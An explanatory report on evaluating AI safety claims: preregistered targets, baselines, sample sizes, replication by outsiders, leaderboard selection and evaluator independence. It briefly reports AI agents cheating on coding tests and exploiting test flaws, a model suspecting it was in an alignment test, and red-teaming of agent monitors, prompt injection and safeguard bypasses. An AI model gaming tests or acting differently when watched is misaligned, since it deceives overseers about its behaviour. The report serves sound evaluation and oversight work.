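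In medicine, non-inferiority trials often succeed. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 found the treatment significantly better on the primary outcome. Seventeen of the 120 had a non-inferiority design, and 15 of those met their margin. A drug that really is as good as the old one should pass in a trial that size, so the high pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the margins were too generous. But small permitted losses can add up, as small increases in risk do from one AI model to the next, so a company that keeps replacing its filter should compare each new one with the original.

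### Objections to registering

An ordinary preregistration can describe the test and leave a space for the model's name, so researchers don't need to write a new plan for every model. Registered reports have to wait for reviewers, so it is fair to object that AI models change too fast for them. Vaid ran the first 14 experiments on one OpenAI model and then repeated the main conditions on others, including Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. If a test is too easy for a new model, the developer can register a harder one before running it.

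Researchers who register a plan can still run other analyses, which answers another objection, that the most important findings are often surprises no plan can contain. Registration only lets readers see which results the researchers had planned for, and a surprise can become the hypothesis of the next study. In Vaid's second experiment, the surprise was that a third of the agents working in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. In the next experiment, Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

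If researchers can amend a plan whenever they like, a chance result is more likely to meet the target, even if they declare every amendment. An amendment does little harm if they make it before they know the results, but a later one makes that part of the study exploratory again, and they should say so.

Publishing a target might also encourage developers to train their tools towards it. That is good if the tool really improves, but harmful if the developer trains on the test prompts or close copies of them. The prompts therefore need to stay secret, but the target can usually be public. If the plan would give too much away, the developer can keep it private until the test is over, or publish only its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file.

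But a developer could privately register targets of 85%, 90% and 95% and reveal only the one that suited the result. A private registration is convincing only if outsiders can see how many plans the developer has deposited for the same test.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody checks whether papers report the targets they registered. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed the reporting guideline that the papers broke. AI research has fewer ways to check and correct papers than medicine does, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

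Once a plan exists, others can at least check the reported results against it. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial, which is little time compared with running one. But they found a public plan written before the trial for only 29 of the 67 trials, and had to use registry entries, which are often briefer, for the rest. A customer or regulator who intends to rely on a result has more reason than a journal to spend those hours.

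### A registered target still needs a reason

Registration shows when a developer chose a target, but not whether the target was a good one. The invented company could register a target of 85% even though its old keyword filter already stops 90%. It could then truthfully announce that the new tool had beaten a preregistered target.

The metric can also be too easy. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that predicted how far posts would spread on social media. The model was close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, but it explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. Few posts reach ten re-posts, so a rule that always answered "no" would also have scored very well on the easier task. Meeting a target of 95% accuracy on that task would have meant almost nothing, even if the target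 had been registered in advance.

Justifying a target means giving a reason for the number that doesn't depend on the result, and registration lets outsiders challenge that reason before the test. Suppose the company had registered that the new tool must stop at least 3 points more than the keyword filter, because a smaller gain wouldn't cover its extra cost. Anyone who thought 3 points was too lenient could have objected. The new tool's gain in the example was 2 points, so it would have failed.

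## Do reported results hold when outsiders test?

A developer can register a sensible target, meet it, and still publish a figure that nobody else can reproduce. An outsider's score can differ because of the test set, the effort spent on getting good work out of the model, the scoring or the baseline. For example, changing the answer format alone lowered o3's score on the virology test from 59% to 44%.

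### Two scores for one model

METR wrote RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means an AI agent did no better than the solution it started with, and 1 means it matched an expert's solution. To check whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could dangerously speed up AI research, Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks and reported an average score of 0.24. The previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), scored 0.21.

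METR had already measured a score of 0.51 for that older model on the same four tasks, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. That was about twice the newer model's score in Anthropic's test.

Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because the infrastructure differed, but it did not discuss the 0.51. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic might have made too little effort to get good work out of the model, in which case its results would mean very little. But Stein-Perlman had not investigated how METR calculated its scores, which could matter a great deal.

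METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains that, to find out what a model could do in eight hours, METR ran it 16 times for half an hour each and kept the best result. It used different numbers of runs for other models. Anthropic reported an average. If a model matches the expert in 21% of its runs and scores zero in the rest, its average score is 0.21, but its average best of three runs is 1 − 0.79³, or 0.51. The difference in scoring alone could therefore produce the whole gap. Real runs also earn partial scores, so this example doesn't prove that it did, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown.

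Keeping the best run is reasonable if a user could also measure each result and choose the best. It is less reasonable when luck plays a large part. METR left out one RE-Bench task because models often did well on it by picking lucky numbers.

Anthropic described 0.24 as "well below human performance" by comparing it with the expert solution. But METR's human experts averaged only 0.64 after eight hours, in a study with 71 attempts by 61 people. A score of 0.51 is about four-fifths of that average, although the comparison is rough because the human figure covers more than these four tasks. Newer models have since made this dispute out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists an average of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 when METR's runs are marked only as passes or failures.

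Effort made a clearer difference in CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published. Meta's models scored badly, and the company concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers let models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%, according to Stein-Perlman. Meta listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation in its next version of the tests, but kept the same method.

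Outsiders can also put too little effort into a test. METR spent less time on DeepSeek-V3 than on other models, and changing the program that ran the model improved its performance significantly. METR speculated that more work wouldn't change its conclusions much, but it couldn't say how capable the model might be. For dangerous abilities, the higher of two honest scores is usually more informative, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also try several set-ups.

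### Accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the true figure was around 53% for non-academic text. The FTC said the tool fell short because its underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

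According to the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had not built or trained the model. The model had learned from abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado told customers that the training material included blogs and Wikipedia. The company also had not tested whether the detector was as accurate on the kind of text its customers submitted. The 98% figure may have been right for academic abstracts, but Workado advertised it for all text.

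The FTC describes its 53% figure in two ways. In its analysis, the 53% is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector classified correctly. In its announcement, it is the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, so the number of false alarms is unclear. Under the first description, the detector would have been right about 74% of an even mix of human and AI texts if it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, but no better than chance if it wrongly flagged 53% of them. Truth in Advertising calls the result "a hair better than a coin toss", which is true only if the detector was also wrong about nearly half of human texts. Under either description, the detector was far less accurate than the advertisement claimed.

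The FTC approved a final settlement with Workado by three votes to none. The company may not advertise the accuracy of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. The FTC's proposed terms also required the company to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Because Workado settled, no court considered the allegations.

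The Texas case against Pieces Technologies is harder to judge. Pieces sold hospitals software that uses AI to write summaries from patient data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company said its rate of "critical" hallucinations, or made-up statements, was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones was below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit.

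The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated, called these figures "likely inaccurate", and announced a settlement in September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Pieces denied any wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reported, maintained that its error rate was accurate. The company paid no money, but the agreement included disclosure requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

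The state does not appear to have published its own error rate, so nobody can say how large the gap was between the claimed and actual rates, or what caused it. But the claim would have taken a lot of checking to support. If the rate is per summary, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At two minutes per summary, that would take 10,000 hours. A hospital could have learned a lot by asking how many summaries Pieces had checked and who had checked them.

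### A test with no successful attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the coding agent Claude Code, and 0.00% of attacks succeeded across 72 scenarios run ten times each. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) later reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% on a small sample.

Both results can be right. If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would be good evidence that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the test would be only as informative as 72 runs, and the limit would be about 4%. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test set. An outsider who designs an attack for one particular system, as real attackers do, is drawing from a different set.

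The small sample doesn't weaken this objection much. If an attack worked less than 1% of the time, the chance of three successes in five attempts would be about 1 in 100,000. But the 60% to 80% success rate is for one line of attack, so it isn't an estimate of the share of all attacks that would succeed.

### Figures that held up

These cases are discouraging partly because of how they came to light. Regulators investigate claims they already doubt, and a researcher who breaks a product has more to write about than one who fails. The cases therefore can't show how often developers' figures are wrong.

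METR's report on DeepSeek-V3 supported the high score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Since the questions are public, the model might have seen the answers in training. METR tested it on the original questions, on versions that another AI model had reworded, and on 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. The model did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. METR concluded that memorised answers were unlikely to explain the score.

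The 18 questions were too few to settle the matter alone. With a score near 60%, the 95% interval would be about ±23 points, so they could reveal a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. The reworded set was larger, but a model that had memorised an answer might still recognise the reworded question. Because the two checks have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing.

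Protections against attack also held in one public test. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had been told never to reveal secrets in response to an email. The challenge didn't test a figure that Anthropic had published, so it doesn't strictly confirm a reported result.

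Many outside tests depend on the developer's help. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 evaluations up to November 2025. METR carried out ten of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work. In September 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence.

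Some of this newer work goes beyond repeating a test. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses both times. METR also reviews the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely, a problem that rerunning a benchmark would not have exposed.

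### Private testing on a public leaderboard

An outside test can still mislead if developers choose which of their results appear on it. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site's operators rank the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that the operators had let a few large developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

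If all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points. A developer could therefore climb the ranking by entering the same model repeatedly and withdrawing the copies that scored lower.

The operators replied that a developer who submits more versions isn't being unfair to the others, and invited all developers to submit more. They also objected that the researchers' simulation treated the versions as equally good. They argued that nobody would say the best shooter in basketball leads the statistics only because someone picked the highest number.

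That is a fair objection to assuming that the whole lead is luck, but some of it may still be. The operators can remove the luck by ranking the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice. A developer with 27 trials would still have the advantage of having learned more about what voters like. That makes the model better only if voters' tastes match what its users need.

### A standing outside test

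Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety test results, avoids this kind of selection because the company tests new models itself. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, runs each new release on them and says that it publishes every result. The site has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, along with a description of the methods and a log of changes. Anyone may reuse the charts and their data. Three of the newest reports include these results:

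| Model | Chemical weapons: attacks that succeed | Biological weapons: attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks: runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone with 50 tries at 1.4% each would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the success rates per attempt and per participant still differed widely in Gray Swan's public contest in November. Participants succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, while 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

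Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. But this also prevents outsiders from checking the items for wrong labels or near-duplicates, so they have to trust Gray Swan on these points instead of the developer. Gray Swan does apply the same test to competing models, which makes its comparisons more useful than comparing the developers' own reports.

Gray Swan also sells products that test AI systems for weaknesses and protect them from attack, so it benefits when customers worry about unprotected models. In its November contest, the easiest model to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4% of attempts. On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name it uses for its own hardened models. Gray Swan may have scored its own product fairly on its own private test, but customers would have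 better evidence if someone else ran the test.

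## What should an independent evaluation require?

Hiring an outside tester doesn't stop a developer from setting its target after seeing the results or leaving out an unflattering baseline. Several organisations have published guides to testing AI models and reporting the results, but few of these guides address either problem directly.

### What existing standards ask for

STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, comes closest to asking for a target set in advance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, then set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. For each test, a report gets full credit only if the developer says which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether it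 chose those scores before or after the test. The developer must also say what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it had registered this publicly or with a credible third party.

STREAM grades how openly a developer reports its tests. As it is worded, a developer can earn full credit by admitting that it registered nothing in advance. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report could satisfy STREAM even if the tests were badly flawed. A high grade therefore doesn't show that the developer set its target before seeing the results.

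STREAM also calls for an interval around each score, the number of runs, and details of any human experts used for comparison, including how much time they had and what motivated them to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues worry that unmotivated experts will score too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. But a neglected baseline makes a safety tool look better, so its developer has less reason to notice the problem.

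OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly about effort and cheating. It cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process and write improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. In another example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Readers need to know about both kinds of adjustment. But OpenAI's list of what to report doesn't include a confidence interval, a target or the date the target was set.

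The US, the UK and the EU are among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In *Best Practice* (2026), the network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run a test, to use statistically robust baselines, and to record every change to the procedure and its effect on the results. However, the guide excludes the three things a buyer of a safety tool most needs: tests of safeguards, tests of how often a model misbehaves, and the interpretation of results.

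Canada's industry department (ISED), a member of the network, covers some of this in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It proposes that evaluators report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and disclose their relationship with the developer.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released the first public draft of its guide AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST invited comments until the end of March, and the international network was still linking to that draft in July. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. Like the network's guide, the draft concentrates on what models can do, and researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to widen the scope of the final version. In November, NIST published another draft, *Towards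 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers testing. According to the International Network, an appendix to its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must support the conclusion drawn from it, the result must carry over to real conditions, and others must be able to repeat it. A developer could meet all three requirements and still set its target after seeing the results, because they cover the quality of the measurement, not the score that counts as good enough.

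| What a report should include | McCaslin and colleagues | OpenAI | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the deciding score came before the results | Yes | No | No |
| A comparison score | Human experts, or a justified substitute | Rival systems, if the claim is a comparison | Other models |
| A confidence interval | Yes | No | Yes, almost always |
| The tester's ties to the developer | Affiliations of test writers and graders | No | Yes |

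None of these three guides calls for reporting how many versions of a tool the developer tried, which baseline it used to calculate headroom, or whether it tuned the baselines as carefully as its own product. OpenAI does recommend using the same tasks, scoring and budget for the systems being compared. Only STREAM calls for reporting when the developer chose the deciding score, and it doesn't require the developer to choose it in advance.

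### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a tool fails on a share p of harmful prompts. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean result is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 3/0.001, or about 3,000, clean trials. Any failures raise the number:

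| Claimed failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

The tester has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,750 trials with one failure allowed. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

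A good tool could also easily fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A tool that fails 0.05% of the time, half the claimed limit, would pass only about 22% of the time. Its developer would do better to plan a test of about 19,500 trials that allows up to 12 failures, which the tool would pass about 80% of the time.

Comparing two systems' harm rates usually takes more prompts than showing that one system's rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that 299 trials with no harmful result are enough to claim a harm rate below 1%. But a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

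### Repeated runs of one scenario

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent. Ten runs of the same scenario aren't independent, because whatever makes a system safe in the first run will probably make it safe in the other nine. If a filter blocks a prompt because it contains the word "bomb", it will block that prompt every time, and repeating the prompt doesn't test how the filter handles one that avoids the word.

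Suppose a tester runs 300 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. The 3,000 runs seem to support a claim of "below 0.1%", but the correction for related prompts gives higher limits:

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | about 1,580 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | about 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

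Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate and recommends statistical models that represent the correlation directly. But a test with no failures can't reveal the correlation, because every run has the same result. The tester has to estimate it from an earlier test that produced failures, or assume the worst case and count each scenario once, however many runs it had.

Repeats are still useful for finding occasional failures. If a scenario causes harm in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it. But a tester who wants to show that the overall failure rate is low should use the same number of runs to test 3,000 different scenarios.

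### Claims that no feasible test supports

Kaur also asks how much a result with no failures should sway someone undecided between two possible harm rates, one half the other. With no failures on 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench set, the evidence favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Such a result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

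For a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, even a factor of two would take about 139,000 independent prompts. Kaur assumes that no realistic test could exceed 100,000 prompts, so the lowest rate for which a test could reach that factor is about 1.4 in 100,000. For lower rates, a clean prompt test can't provide even a factor of two, and a developer needs another kind of evidence. No number of clean trials can support a claim that a tool "never" fails.

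The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and automated testing may raise it. Gray Swan's November contest attracted millions of attempts, but participants could learn from each failure, so the attempts were far from independent.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because an expert's attempts build on one another and so aren't independent. In an invented example, a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new system, that result favours "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of nine. With a fixed list, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to favour a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1% as strongly.

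If a team can break 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. Testers should therefore report how often their attackers succeed against systems known to be weak and against systems known to be strong. Kaur found that developers almost never do so. The success rate against strong systems is hard to measure because nobody can be sure which systems are safe, but a rough upper limit would still be useful.

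### A protocol for the invented example

The company in the example announced that its tool "blocks 92% of harmful requests, above our 90% target". An evaluation that corrected the faults in that claim would have seven steps.

1. Record the claim, the target and the reason for it with a third party. The company registers that the new tool must stop at least 3 points more harmful prompts than its keyword filter to justify the extra cost. It also sets a limit of 7% on harmless prompts blocked, because its support staff couldn't handle more complaints. If the tool misses either target, the company will keep the keyword filter.

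2. Name the baselines and give them equal tuning. The company chooses the model alone, the keyword filter and the best earlier filter. It has tried 20 versions of its own tool, so it also tries 20 versions of each rival filter, with the same tuning prompts and staff time. It invites the maker of the earlier filter to suggest settings, since the maker has every reason to want a high score.

3. Fix the cut-offs on separate data. The company adjusts each filter to block no more than 6% of the harmless tuning prompts, then freezes all three and deposits a hash of each.

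4. Hold the test set back. An outside evaluator collects 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts that the company has never seen, with no two from the same template. People check the labels and a sample of the automatic judge's decisions. After the test, the company knows its score and may adjust its tool in response, so the next version needs new prompts.

5. Log every run. The evaluator runs the final test on its own computers, so the company can't leave out a bad result. The log shows 60 tuning runs and one final run for each of the four systems. The plan also says who may order a rerun after a crash, and that this person must decide without seeing the score.

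6. Report the raw counts, the intervals and the headroom closed from each baseline, so that readers can recalculate any percentage.

7. List every departure from the plan. Suppose the judge couldn't read the new tool's output on 12 harmful prompts and the plan had no rule for this. The company counts them as failures and reports that leaving them out would raise the score from 92.0% to 92.4%, which would still miss the target.

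The company uses 2,500 harmful prompts because 500 would leave too much to chance. Suppose the new tool and the keyword filter give different results on 14% of prompts, as in the less favourable of the two earlier cases. If the new tool is truly 4 points better, it would reach the 3-point target about 73% of the time with 500 prompts and 91% with 2,500. If it is only 2 points better, it would reach the target about 27% of the time with 500 prompts and 9% with 2,500.

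If all the success rates turn out the same as before, the new tool stops 2,300 of the 2,500 harmful prompts, with these comparisons:

| Baseline | Harmful prompts stopped | New tool's gain, with 95% interval | Headroom closed, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2,000 (80%) | +12 points (10.7 to 13.3) | 60% (56% to 64%) |
| Keyword filter | 2,250 (90%) | +2 points (0.5 to 3.5) | 20% (7% to 33%) |
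| Best earlier filter | 2,325 (93%) | −1 point (−2.2 to 0.2) | −14% (−32% to 4%) |

The last row assumes that the new tool and the earlier filter give different results on 9% of prompts. The company's announcement would now read something like this:

> Our new tool stopped 92% of 2,500 unseen harmful prompts (95% interval 90.9% to 93.1%). This is 2 points more than our keyword filter stopped, but short of our registered target of a 3-point gain. The best earlier filter stopped 93%. The new tool blocked 6% of harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the keyword filter and 6% for the earlier one.

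The tool's score is still 92%, but a customer would now have good reason to try the earlier filter first. The results don't prove that the earlier filter is better, since the interval for that comparison includes zero. They show that the new tool stops more harmful prompts than the keyword filter. Its true advantage could even be 3 points, but the company had agreed to judge it by the measured gain.

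### Who pays, and who chooses the tests

Even a good protocol depends on a tester that can refuse the developer's requests. A tester hoping for another contract has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by accepting no payment for its evaluations, but the money then has to come from donors, governments or the customers who rely on the results. If the developer pays, it can pay in full before the test begins so that the fee doesn't depend on the score. The tester may still want repeat business, so disclosing the relationship matters.

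The choice of test can favour the developer too. When the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards on GPT-5.5, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied, and found a single method that defeated the safeguards on all of them. That is convincing evidence of a weakness, because OpenAI had no reason to choose requests that would embarrass it. If the institute had found nothing, readers would have wondered whether other requests would have worked. An evaluator can use the developer's tests as well as its own, but it needs to report the results separately.

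Government testing programmes can take this choice away from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary scheme in which NIST tests submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. The scheme began with only a few datasets and tasks, and NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results.

### Access and the right to publish

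A tester who can only send prompts to a finished product can't tell whether the safety tool or the model itself blocked a prompt. To run the protocol above, the evaluator needs the model with and without the tool, the filter's scores as well as its decisions, and enough time before the release for the results to influence it.

Evaluators of whole models may also need to see the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the control samples. It may have behaved well because of that suspicion, which Apollo could see only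 because OpenAI had given it access to the reasoning.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful. That requires, among other things, giving evaluators the right to publish. Suppose a developer commissions five independent tests of a tool that has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the developer can block any report it dislikes, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to publish and can hide every failure.

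The contract should therefore let the evaluator publish its report whatever the result. The evaluator should also announce the test before it starts, so that people will notice if no report appears. The developer can have a fixed period to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of dangerous details, but the evaluator should make the final decision. OpenAI's playbook, a guide to trustworthy outside evaluations, doesn't discuss payment or the right to publish.

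### Security, trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers have good reasons for some limits on access and disclosure. Giving an outsider access to an unreleased model creates another way for thieves to steal it. A full account of how a filter works could help competitors copy it and attackers get around it. ISED warns that publishing everything about a successful attack would give the public a step-by-step guide to repeating it. It also advises keeping a large share of test questions private.

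The usual way to handle sensitive material is attestation, in which the developer shows it to a trusted third party, such as a government AI institute, which then publishes a statement about it. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no credit for leaving out sensitive details. ISED similarly suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which needs to know about weaknesses to fix them.

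A third party's attestation is useful only if it is specific. If the third party says only that "the testing was rigorous", readers have to trust its judgment without knowing what it examined. It would be better to say, for example, that it received the target on 3 March, that the test began on 10 March, and that the published counts match the log. The third party should also disclose anything it asked to see and didn't receive.

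Most of the protocol doesn't need to be kept secret. An attacker may learn something from a breakdown of results by type of attack. But the number of prompts, the overall uncertainty interval, the baseline scores and the date the developer set its target would reveal very little, and a developer that withholds them on security grounds should have to explain how an attacker could use them.
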